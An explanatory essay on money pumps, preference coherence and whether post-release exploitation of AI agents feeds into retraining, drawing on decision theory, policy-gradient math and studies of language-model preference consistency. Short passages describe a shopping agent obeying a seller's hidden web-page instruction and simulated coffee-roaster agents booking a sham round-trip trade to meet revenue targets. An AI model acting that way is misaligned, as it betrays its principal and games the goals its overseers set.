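# How exploitation of AI systems after release reaches their training, and what that training corrects

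## Inconsistent preferences, exploitation and what a training loss can see

An agent has inconsistent preferences when no single ranking of outcomes fits its choices. Philosophers and economists have long argued that another party can exploit such an agent by leading it through a series of choices that each look good to it but together leave it worse off. The same can happen to an AI system that shops, books or negotiates for a person. Developers shape such a system mostly before release, by adjusting it until it scores well in the situations that come up in training. If nobody exploits the system in those situations, training does not directly penalize the weakness, and correction has to come from what happens after release.

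"Preference" here means a disposition to choose one thing over another. It implies nothing about whether the system has feelings on the matter.

### Three phone plans

Suppose a person asks an AI agent to manage a phone contract, and three plans are available. Plan A has the best coverage and costs $30 a month, plan B has middling coverage at $25, and plan C has the worst coverage at $20. When two plans differ by $5, the agent picks the one with better coverage, so it prefers A to B and B to C. When they differ by $10, it picks the cheaper one, so it prefers C to A. Each preference is sensible enough on its own, but together they form a cycle.

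The agent starts with plan A. A seller offers C for a switching fee of $1, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. The seller then offers B for another dollar, then A for a third, and the agent accepts each time. The agent now holds the plan it began with, its principal (the person it acts for) is $3 poorer, and the seller can repeat the cycle.

A money pump is a series of trades like this, each accepted willingly, that returns an agent to where it began but with less money. Exploitation is broader and covers any case where a counterparty (whoever is on the other side of the deal) gains by leading the system through choices that predictably leave it or its principal worse off.

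*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out that a money pump works only if the agent prefers each swap even after paying the fee, and that arbitrarily small fees need not exist. An agent whose preferences are all weaker than the smallest possible payment would go round the circle only if the swaps were free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, rules this out by assuming that an agent who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would always make some small sacrifice for it. Gustafsson adds that a pump counts against an agent's preferences only if the agent knew in advance which offers were coming, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality.

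### Coherent preferences and unexploitable ones

Preferences are coherent when they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. An agent with coherent preferences behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Gustafsson lists four axioms that suffice for this when each option has finitely many possible outcomes.

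- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: a preference for X over Y survives when some fixed chance of a third option dilutes both equally.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, then a gamble between X and Z beats Y when X is likely enough, and loses to Y when Z is likely enough.

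The shopping agent violates transitivity because it prefers plan A to B, B to C and C to A. No three numerical scores can be ordered that way. Requiring coherence doesn't determine which ranking the agent should have instead. Three plans have six coherent strict rankings, and at most one matches what the principal wants.

Being unexploitable is a weaker property than being coherent, and the shopping agent can become unexploitable while its preferences remain circular. Suppose it knows all three offers in advance and reasons backward from the last. If it held B, it would pay for A, so accepting B at the second offer would leave it with A and $3 poorer. It would rather keep C. It therefore pays $1 for C, which it prefers to its original plan, and refuses the next swap. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty uses the term "foresight response" for the general reply that an agent can see the exploitation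 coming and decline to trade.

Philosophers have built money pumps that work even on an agent that looks ahead. In one of Gustafsson's, applied here to the phone plans, the seller announces a sequence of offers. The agent can first pay $1 to keep plan A and end the conversation. If it refuses, the seller will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if it refuses that too, to swap A for C. The agent would accept C at the last step, so the middle step is a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first step is therefore a choice between B and A less a dollar. The agent prefers A less a dollar, so looking ahead leads it to pay $1 for a plan it already had.

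Even so, an agent that turned down every offer would keep plan A and all of its money. It would act against its own preferences at some step, but nobody could pump it. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, notes that the existing objections to money-pump arguments likewise show how someone can avoid exploitation without resolving the circular preferences behind it. Levy argues that parallel objections work against a newer, synchronic version of the pump.

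Incomplete preferences give a cleaner case. Suppose the agent has no preference between plan A and a rail pass, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't create a preference. It might swap A for the pass and later pay $1 to swap back, ending up with A and one dollar less. It can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one it already turned down. If it knows which offers are coming, it can follow this rule without ever acting against a preference. It remains incoherent, however, because its preferences are still incomplete. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* suggests that the threat of exploitation nevertheless pushes advanced AI systems toward coherence, but this is disputed.

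### How training changes a model

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model goes through an enormous body of text and at each point assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training loss measures how poorly it predicted the text, and for each token it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss. The text may well include accounts of money pumps, since philosophers have written many, but the loss at this stage penalizes only bad predictions of that text, and the model makes no trades in which it could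 lose anything.

Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant or agent. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a pipeline. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, usually comes first, followed by one or more stages of training on preferences or rewards. Developers keep revising models after release, and each new version may lose some of what earlier training established.

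Reinforcement learning, the method behind many of those later stages, needs only a score, not an example answer to imitate. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the loop for language models. Developers draw a prompt from a dataset, the model writes a completion, and a second model, the reward model, scores it. An optimizer then adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring completions more likely. The reward model is trained on preference data, which are records of which of several responses people or models judged better. Where a computer can check the answer, as with a math problem, the check can supply the score.

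### The weight of a situation that never occurs

The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows exactly what happens to a situation that training leaves out. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, θ for its weights and J(θ) for the average reward it earns. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the reward fastest, is

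∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the model encounters situation s under its current behavior. ∇π(a | s) is the direction in the weights that makes action a more likely in that situation, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward from taking that action and then continuing to behave as it currently does. Training therefore pushes the model toward each action in proportion to its expected reward, and counts each situation in proportion to how often it arises.

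Nobody can compute the whole sum for a language model, so developers estimate it from samples, and a situation contributes to the estimate only if it appears in one of them. Lambert gives the sampled update as Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇log π(a | s), where Ψ is a score for how good the action was. The update makes the action more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Let s* be the situation in the middle of the pump where the agent has just paid a dollar to move from A to C and the seller offers B for another dollar. If no training episode reaches s*, d(s*) is zero, and so is everything it multiplies, whether the agent would lose $3 or $3 million. Training is also likely to miss s* if it is very rare. If s* occurs on average once in ten million episodes and training runs for one million, the chance that it appears at all is about 10 percent.

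Training on the swaps one at a time would not fill the gap. Suppose each episode contains a single offer, and the reward model scores the agent's answer. If the people behind the preference data also compare plans in pairs, choosing by coverage when prices are close and by price when they are not, the agent earns a good score each time it accepts a swap. The $3 loss arises only over the full series of swaps, which no scored episode contains, so this training would reinforce the circle.

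Training can still change behavior in the missing situation indirectly. After a small step Δθ in the weights, the probability of accepting the offer in s* changes by roughly ∇π(accept | s*) · Δθ. This product measures how much the step overlaps with the weights that govern acceptance there. The overlap would be zero in a system that stored a separate number for each situation, but neural networks don't. Sutton and colleagues assume far fewer parameters than situations, so each weight affects many of them. Training an agent to refuse a fee for a worse hotel room might therefore make it refuse the second phone swap too, but it might equally make the agent more willing to swap or have no effect. The sign and size of the effect depend on how the network represents the two cases, and nothing in the expression favors changes that turn the circular preferences into a ranking.

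### Training, freezing and release

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The released model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it learns nothing from them. Its developer may collect feedback, fine-tune a new version on it, then evaluate and release that version. If the shopping agent loses $3 on Monday, its weights are still the same on Tuesday, and the next seller to find the circle in its preferences can collect another $3. Every other agent running on those weights has the same weakness.

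Developers have practical reasons to freeze a model's weights after release. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model between release and retirement accumulates benchmark reports, adversarial reviews, integration tests and sometimes an external sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, those documents no longer describe the model. *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalistic account in Transformer, adds that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated on all their feedback. New training also tends to overwrite what a network has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

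Products that seem to remember their users mostly do so without changing the model's weights. They store notes in a separate database and add the relevant ones to the model's input when it next answers. A note about the phone plans could change what the shopping agent does next week while its weights, and the circular preferences in them, stayed the same.

Doing better than this is usually called "continual learning", a term people use in two senses. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses it to mean that the weights keep changing as the model works, so that training and deployment merge into one process. Hou and colleagues also count changes outside the weights, such as memory, libraries of reusable skills and revised instructions. The broad sense, which covers any lasting improvement from experience after release, is more useful for asking whether a loss has any later effect, while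 the narrow sense matters for asking whether the preferences themselves change. If preferences did change through updates to the weights, the $3 lost on Monday could in principle alter how the agent chooses on Tuesday, but the tests that developers ran before release would then no longer describe the system in use.

Some people expected the freeze to end soon. Transformer quotes a prediction by the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, and *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that weight-based methods may be closer than researchers assume. As of December 2026, large scheduled training runs are still the rule. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic postponed its next run, which had a planned start date, by at least six weeks to improve its security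 and the model's alignment. The delay is weaker evidence about the smaller updates between releases, and a few developers now update weights repeatedly from live use.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) still described a language model as something "trained once, frozen and deployed," though its own experiment was a laboratory exception. The researchers gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its weights, its graded answers to practice math problems and the means to run itself, and let it write new weight values directly, without a training algorithm. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen, while smaller models from the same family either made no edit or broke themselves. The researchers had chosen and graded the problems the model worked from, whereas an agent that has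 just paid $3 for its own phone plan gets no such grade unless someone notices the loss.

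## The argument that exploitation after release makes AI systems coherent

The shopping agent with circular preferences loses $3 each time a seller leads it around its three phone plans, and because its weights stay fixed after release, it will do the same tomorrow. One might still expect the next version to be free of the circle, because sellers will find it, customers will complain about their bills, and the developer will train on the complaints. If training generally removed inconsistencies this way, AI systems would grow more coherent the longer people used them, and developers wouldn't have to find each flaw before release.

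### Five premises

That expectation needs five things to be true.

1. Counterparties exploit the inconsistency in ordinary use. If nobody does, no such loss occurs and there is nothing to learn from.
2. Some record of the exploitation reaches the developer. Otherwise the principal is poorer, but the developer's data look just as they would if the seller had never called.
3. The record counts the event as a loss. A customer who sees three friendly offers and three quick acceptances might rate the agent highly, and training on that rating makes the swaps more likely.
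4. The record changes the weights in time. If it arrives after the developer has replaced the model, it describes the weaknesses of a system that nobody runs any more.
5. The update produces consistent preferences. The agent might instead learn to refuse one seller's script, or to refuse every change of plan, with the circle still there underneath.

Most of these failures leave the agent unchanged. A record with the wrong sign makes it worse by strengthening the habit that caused the loss. If an update stops the exploitation without producing a ranking, the customer gets much of what they wanted, even though the prediction of coherence was false. Someone could therefore consistently believe that use makes AI agents safer to shop with and deny that it makes them coherent.

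AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives four conditions for the threat of loss to change an entity without outside help. The entity must be able to detect the flaw in its preferences, face a realistic chance of loss large enough to make the flaw a priority, be motivated by that prospect to become coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. An agent with frozen weights fails the last condition. An outsider with power over the agent, such as its creator, might meet similar conditions, and the five premises describe one way a developer could do so. Detecting the flaw is hard for the developer too, because no single swap of phone plans looks wrong.

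Language models do seem to have inconsistent preferences to correct. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether their inconsistent choices are noise around a single ranking. If they were, a model that picked A over B 80 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. Every combination of model and dataset in the study broke this pattern by more than such noise could explain. But a model can fail this test without being open to a money pump. If it picked A over C only 60 percent of the time, it would fail, yet its majority choices would still form a ranking, with no cycle for a seller to exploit.

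### Yudkowsky's reply to Shah

Whether correction needs an exploiter at all came up in an argument about something else, namely whether coherence arguments show that advanced AI will pursue goals. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), argued that they don't, because one can write down a utility function that any agent whatever maximizes:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

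The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other behavior would score higher. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A". Both count as expected-utility maximizers, although neither pursues anything in the everyday sense and there is no particular way to exploit either. The same construction applies to the shopping agent. If it values the whole history of going from A to C to B to A and paying $3, then the seller's trades gave it the outcome it values.

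Eliezer Yudkowsky, a main proponent of coherence arguments, replied that this misses how the argument works. Almost any reinforcement learning environment that bases reward on later outcomes will penalize strategies that keep returning to where they started. He thinks the same process explains why organisms mostly behave in daily life as if they had ranked desires.

This account has no exploiter and doesn't need one, because Q(s, a) in the policy gradient already counts whatever follows an action. Suppose an agent practices on a website that openly lists its fees for switching plans, and its score is the value of its final plan minus what it spent. An agent that switches from plan A to C to B and back to A scores $3 less than one that keeps plan A, so training makes keeping plan A more likely. A coding agent could learn something similar if it rewrote a function to make it faster, then clearer,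 then shorter, and was back at the original version when time ran out.

Shah's best answer is that Yudkowsky has added a premise. Running in circles is a mistake only if outcomes matter to the agent, and Yudkowsky's reason for thinking they do is a prediction about how developers train. Shah had allowed for this, writing that the claim that nobody would build an aimless agent rests on empirical facts about the builders. The two positions are compatible, but Yudkowsky's reply applies only to what training grades. It doesn't cover a shopping agent whose training scores each phone offer separately. His argument depends on which wasteful circles the training tasks contain rather than on who exploits the agent after release.

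### A pressure of unknown size

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answered Shah on different grounds. Grace argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs that actually produce its behavior, even though an observer can always find a utility function that fits that behavior. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership whose extra classes they can't attend. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, but weighs the two differently from one comparison to the next, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could say it wanted this sequence.

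Grace describes three ways such losses could make AI systems more coherent. The agent might reform itself, its makers or a selection process might favor more coherent versions, or coherent agents might outcompete the others. She works through only self-reform and expects the other two to be similar, though she hasn't thought them through. For a released model with fixed weights, changes by its makers matter more than self-reform, because the model can't rewrite itself. The makers may well have a reason to act, since, as Grace points out in a note, the makers and users of the gym assistant also prefer money to nothing.

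Competition, unlike correction, can make a group more coherent without changing any of its members. In the discussion of Shah's essay, one participant imagined a classroom stock market whose students don't care about play money and only want to push prices to funny numbers. Anyone who did care could easily profit at their expense. Another participant answered that the pranksters would soon run out of money and leave the trading to people who followed coherent procedures. Both can be right, because the pranksters can drop out of the market without becoming more coherent themselves. Similarly, customers might abandon a shopping agent that wastes their money, which would change the mix of agents in use without changing any agent's preferences.

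AI Impacts concludes only that the pressure toward coherence is not zero, and allows that it may often be too weak to matter. Grace observes that after hundreds of thousands of years of exposure to whatever pressure exists, humans still violate the axioms in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers break the independence axiom. She adds that engineers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution ages, so the human record doesn't show how fast AI systems could change.

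Even if all of this is true, nothing may change, because the incentive has to outweigh the expense and risk of acting on it. The gym assistant wastes about a dollar a week. Retraining it means repeating the tests used to certify the old weights and risking damage to things it already does well. The repair isn't worth it for one user, but it probably is for ten million users with the same assistant. Grace's argument makes a direction of change likely, but it doesn't include the figures needed to predict the amount.

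### Staying unexploited without maximizing expected utility

The philosopher Adam Bales rejects both premises of a stronger argument: advanced AI will avoid exploitation, and only expected-utility maximizers avoid exploitation, so advanced AI will behave like an expected-utility maximizer.

One problem is that no money pump exists for the continuity axiom. An agent might pay a penny to remove a 10 percent risk of some dreaded outcome, and the same penny to remove any smaller risk, however tiny. These preferences look strange and violate continuity, but nobody can use them to guarantee the agent a loss. An agent could therefore be immune to every known money pump and still not maximize expected utility.

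The other problem is that immunity may not be worth having. Bales's example is a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, so the board's preferences form a circle even though each director's ranking may be consistent. Companies face strong commercial pressure to decide well, yet many keep majority voting. Presumably the circles seldom do them much harm, or voting has advantages that make up for the harm.

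Bales gives reasons to think the same could hold for AI. A weakness does no harm unless someone exploits it, and to do that, a counterparty has to know about it, want to profit from it and have the right goods to trade. Coherence also gives little protection against most of the ways people take advantage of each other, such as lying or knowing more about the market. A developer might do better to improve the agent's knowledge of phone contracts than to make its preferences transitive. And exact expected-utility maximization over a detailed picture of the world is computationally intractable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also makes this point when it argues that maximizing expected utility isn't always the best use of limited resources.

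The analogy with company boards is weak in one respect. An outsider who works out a board's voting circle can use it only on that board, but a seller who discovers an AI agent's circle can try it on every customer who uses the agent. This makes the circle more profitable to find and more worthwhile to fix. Bales's fallback position allows for this. He thinks it plausible that the threat of exploitation would push AI systems partway toward unexploitable behavior, mostly in situations they are likely to meet and where the risk is serious. That claim can support the argument from use after release, but only if the argument's conclusion is limited to approximate coherence in the situations that come up.

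### Thornley on gaps in preferences

Elliott Thornley's objection concerns completeness. *There are no coherence theorems*, which Thornley wrote as EJT, examines the mathematical results cited for the claim that an agent which doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose strategies it could have improved on. None of them establishes this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links the four axioms to expected-utility maximization but doesn't involve losses. The complete class theorem does cover strategies that are worse than other available ones, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. That leaves money-pump arguments, which depend on substantive assumptions about how the agent chooses.

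An agent with no preference between plan A and a rail pass can protect itself by never taking anything worse than an option it turned down. Thornley proves that this rule need not conflict with the agent's preferences. Suppose an agent that knows which offers are coming gives up A for a choice between B and C, and B is worse than A. The rule forbids B, so it would force the agent to act against its preferences only if C were worse than B. By transitivity, C would then be worse than A too. Since both options would be worse than A, an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

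The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, so it covers agents with gaps in their preferences but not agents with circular preferences. Even if every step in the argument held, exploitation after release would give an agent with gaps no reason to fill them, provided it already followed Thornley's rule. At most, exploitation could push such an agent toward transitivity.

Commenters on Thornley's post objected that the cited results are plainly theorems about coherence, whatever one calls them, and one asked for a concrete example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. The most developed reply was John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Its example is two people, John and David, who share a pizza and trade it for another only if both prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni over mushroom over anchovy, while David ranks anchovy over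 pepperoni over mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

If John and David hold a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, John refuses. If they hold anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. So they can stay stuck with mushroom even though they could reach pepperoni, which both prefer, through these two trades. They do better by signing a contract in advance, in which John gives up the right to block anchovy with some probability and David gives up the right to block pepperoni with some probability. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, and the only change is that some mushroom outcomes become pepperoni outcomes. The contract also fills the gaps in their joint preferences. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer could do the same for an AI system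 before release, or that gradient descent, the weight-adjusting procedure used in training, could do it without anyone intending it.

Thornley answered that an agent that plans over whole sequences of trades will find the route to pepperoni without any contract, and that one that doesn't plan ahead won't know what it missed and so is under no pressure to change. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) supports Thornley with formal theorems. But Thornley granted that a farsighted designer could complete a shortsighted agent's preferences, and that gradient descent might make this hard to avoid. Wentworth still objects that real agents rarely know which trades are coming. Thornley responds that the agent can assign probabilities to future offers and compare the resulting gambles, so the rule remains workable as long as the agent's forecasts are reasonable.

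Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, explains why ordinary training might close the gaps in an agent's preferences. Developers often train agents in environments where the agent can always tell what situation it is in. Every such environment has a best strategy that always picks the same action in the same situation. Thornley counts an agent as lacking a preference between two options only if it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, so an agent trained to that strategy has complete preferences. The designer has to work to keep a gap open, for instance by lowering the reward for repeating a type of choice while hiding from the agent what it chose before. Thornley wants the gap for safety, so that an agent has no preference about when people shut it down. If gradient descent closes gaps by default, it does so during training, without an exploiter.

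### Correction without an exploiter

Training can therefore penalize an inconsistency even when exploitation has no effect on the training. A graded task can penalize circular preferences that nobody set out to exploit, and standard training can fill gaps in preferences that no seller ever found.

Training a model on some choices can also reorder others. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes training an open model to choose among risky options as if it had a particular utility function, at two different levels of risk aversion. The researchers then estimated the model's risk aversion from menus not used in training and recovered both targets with high precision. The experiment also showed that the model's main failures of invariance, in which an irrelevant change alters its choice, were not fixed features of the base model. The researchers trained directly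 toward a chosen utility function, whereas routine post-training has no such target. Still, the result is evidence that a model can acquire a consistent pattern of choice without anyone exploiting the old one.

The way developers collect preference data also pushes toward completeness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) says that people who compare responses generally have to pick one and may not answer that the two are incomparable. The training data then includes a verdict on the phone plan and the rail pass even if nobody had one. The paper considers this a defect because it hides real difficulty in the judgment. Forced choices can also cause another problem. If different people settle the hard comparisons differently, their combined verdicts may form a circle, as the votes of Bales's three directors do.

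Training can also make a model less consistent. Developers often use language models as judges in place of people, and according to *Back to Blackwell* (2026), these judges often rank options in cycles. When a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the trained model has no consistent ranking to learn. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't produce a cycle among three answers to the same prompt. It can still reward the phone-plan circle, because the agent holds a different plan at each swap, which makes each swap an answer to a different prompt.

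A developer could also find circular preferences with a test like the one in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, and a user might notice contradictory advice before losing any money. Exploitation after release can therefore add a correction only for the remaining inconsistencies, which training tasks never penalized, other training didn't happen to remove, and no test caught. These may occur in unusual situations, where records would likely be scarce.

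### From a billion conversations to fifty signals

Exploited cases that draw feedback could be scarce. Suppose, using invented figures, that people hold a billion conversations with a model and 1 in 10,000 exposes an inconsistency. If counterparties exploit 1 in 20 of those, and 1 in 100 of the exploited cases draws any feedback, the billion conversations produce only 50 such cases.

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/20 × 1/100 = 50

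So 100,000 conversations expose an inconsistency, 5,000 end in exploitation, and 50 leave the developer a signal. Feedback can also point the wrong way. Let q be the share of the 50 that counts the event as a loss, and suppose the rest counts it as a success. If every record carries equal weight, the net signal against the behavior is

50q − 50(1 − q) = 50(2q − 1)

At q = 0.8 this comes to 30. At q = 0.5 it is zero, however much money the customers lost. The figure therefore depends as much on who reports losses, and whether they recognize them as losses, as on how many reports arrive. If each record were a coin flip, the net figure would typically land about 7 above or below zero, so a result of 30 would stand out clearly from chance, but 5 would not.

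Fifty records about one circle might be enough for a developer to spot it. If the records are spread across 25 inconsistencies, there are only two for each. With q at 0.8, both records correctly show a loss 64 percent of the time, cancel out 32 percent of the time, and are both wrong 4 percent of the time. The 50 records would also make up only 0.005 percent of a training set of a million comparisons.

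With the same figures, an inconsistency could do more total harm in conversations without an exploiter than in those with one. Of the 100,000 conversations that expose it, 95,000 involve no exploitation. If the agent's own wandering wastes money in just a tenth of those, it causes 9,500 losses, nearly twice as many as exploiters cause. At the same rate of feedback, those losses would produce 95 signals.

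Each figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the figures are unlikely to be independent. A large loss is more likely to draw a complaint than a small one, so a careful exploiter will keep losses small. A seller who automates the phone-plan trick might reach all 100,000 exposed conversations instead of 5,000, which would produce 1,000 signals at the same rate of feedback. Whether the extra signals help depends on q. If q is 0.8, the net signal rises from 30 to 600, but if q is 0.4, it falls from −10 to −200, and training on it would make the agent easier to exploit.

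## Which losses in use come from inconsistent preferences

Exploitation after release can make AI systems coherent only if some of the losses they suffer in use come from inconsistent preferences. Many don't, such as losses to a seller who lies. A loss comes from inconsistent preferences if it would disappear once the system ranked outcomes consistently, while keeping the same beliefs, ability to calculate and idea of whose instructions to follow. If the system's choices already fit a single ranking, the loss has some other cause.

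### Four losses

The clearest case is the agent that pays $3 to switch through its three phone plans and end up back on the one it started with. Any consistent ranking of the plans would prevent this. If the agent ranked C above B above A, for example, it would pay $1 for C and refuse the later swaps, though its principal might dislike plan C.

Suppose an agent prefers plan A when a seller quotes monthly prices and plan B when the seller quotes yearly ones. Plan A costs $30 a month and plan B costs $25, and the extra $5 seems a fair price for A's better coverage. The yearly prices are $360 and $300, and the extra $60 seems too much. The seller can quote monthly prices and charge $1 to move the agent from B to A, then quote yearly prices and charge $1 to move it back. The plans are the same under both descriptions, so an agent that ranked the plans themselves would refuse one of the two swaps.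 If the agent doesn't know the quotes are equivalent, the loss comes from a mistaken belief rather than inconsistent preferences.

The same thing can happen with probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes this as one way to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money for one side whatever happens. Suppose an agent values a bet that pays $1 if some event occurs at 40 cents under one description and 45 cents under another. A counterparty can buy the bet from the agent at 40 cents, sell it back at 45, and keep 5 cents whether or not the event occurs.

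Losses from flattery are harder to classify. Suppose the phone company has its own sales agent, and a customer compliments it into taking $5 a month off plan A, much as customers talked Anthropic's AI-run shop into discounts. If the agent values pleasing friendly people at more than $5, its choice fits a consistent ranking, and the company loses money because the agent's values differ from its own. If the agent cares only about revenue and knows the customer would have paid full price, the compliment has changed nothing it values. Charging this customer $25 and an otherwise identical one $30 is then inconsistent with ranking outcomes by revenue.

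Whether a loss comes from inconsistent preferences therefore depends on what counts as an outcome. The forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* makes the same point about agents that keep paying to go round a cycle. If whole histories count as outcomes, any behavior is consistent, as in Shah's construction. One practical check is to ask the sales agent to choose between two pricing policies, one with discounts for compliments and one without. If it chooses the one without and then gives the discounts anyway, it has contradicted itself about the same outcomes.

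In the last case, a seller hides a line in a web page telling shopping agents to take the two-year contract, and the agent obeys. The agent may rank its preferences consistently, with its principal's wishes at the top. It has mistaken the seller's words for its principal's, and making its preferences more consistent wouldn't help it tell them apart. Developers who harden browser agents against planted instructions are mostly trying to prevent this confusion. But an agent that knew the line came from the seller, and obeyed it in one typeface but not another, would have inconsistent preferences, like the agent that chooses differently by month and by year.

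Agents can also trade in a circle without having circular preferences. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated market, two coffee roasters run by GPT-6 Astra sold each other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each had a revenue target of $20,000 and booked $30,000 from the exchange, so the trade served both agents' goal. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same target, declined a similar offer because the revenue would have no economic substance.

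### How consistent language models' choices are

Measurements suggest that language models seldom have cyclic preferences when the options differ in clear economic ways, but that their choices often change with how the options are presented. The most detailed evidence comes from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, published in July 2026. The researchers asked twelve models, seven with downloadable weights and five proprietary, to choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2 and 18 percent and a standard deviation, a measure of risk, between 10 and 55 percent. None of the models reasoned before answering.

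When one portfolio offered a higher return at lower risk, every model favored it. In sets of three portfolios where a model's first two choices implied the third, Claude 4.5 Haiku made the implied choice 86 percent of the time, and the other eleven models did so at least 95 percent of the time.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others had a much larger effect. The extra option shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives (distinct from the independence axiom for gambles). If the odds change by a factor of r in either direction, the study's score is 2/(1 + r), so no change scores 1. Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. A model would score 0.12 if the extra option shifted the odds about fifteenfold every time.

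The order in which the portfolios appeared also affected the models' choices. The researchers showed the seven open models each pair in both orders and counted how often they picked the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was plainly better. It happened 14 percent of the time when the model had to trade return against risk, and 42 percent of the time when the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own estimated preferences.

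One might expect this to cost little, since it happens mostly when the options are close. The study's estimates suggest otherwise for some models. They give the log-odds of choosing the first portfolio as

α + κ(V₁ − V₂), where V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

Here μ is a portfolio's expected return in percent and σ its standard deviation. β measures the model's aversion to risk, κ how strongly value affects its choice, and α the bonus for being listed first. For Llama 3.1 70B, α is 0.59 and κ is 0.16, so being listed first is worth as much as 3.6 points of V, or roughly 3.6 percentage points of return. One portfolio might have an expected return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 30, and another 8 and 25. With β at 0.0048, the model would choose the 12 percent portfolio 72 percent of the time when it was listed first, and the 8 percent portfolio 55 percent of the time when that one was listed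 first. A seller who controlled the order could therefore charge the model a small fee to swap either portfolio for the other. These percentages are predictions from an average fit, and nobody offered the model actual swaps, but the loss would be of the same kind as with monthly and yearly prices.

The high transitivity scores don't rule this out, because the researchers averaged each comparison over both orders before they looked for cycles. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of averaging can hide inconsistent preferences. The study asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, covering seven moral principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 of the sets, a single ranking matched the more likely answer to every comparison, but only 8 of those 36 had a probability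 of at least 90 percent for every one of those answers. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. Yet when each model's answers were averaged, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, and those four rankings were nearly the same.

These results are still far from random. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and if a model answered each pair by flipping a coin, only about 1 in 400 sets of answers would be consistent with a ranking of all seven. Moral judgments also aren't trades, so a cycle among them doesn't show that the model would pay for a series of trades that left it where it started.

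Order doesn't explain every cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found significant intransitivity even with the wording and order held fixed. In one example, an open model from OpenAI, asked whom a runaway car should hit, picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete. The researchers suggest that such a model draws on several rankings, each consistent on its own, and found that a mixture of rankings often predicted its choices better than one. Wasson and colleagues found less support for this idea, since only 13 of their 60 sets could have come from any mixture of rankings. But the two studies used different models, and Wasson and colleagues applied a stricter test by asking whether a mixture could reproduce the choice probabilities, not just predict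 choices better than a single ranking. If the mixture account is right, a model could follow each ranking consistently and still lose money when the next offer makes it switch to another.

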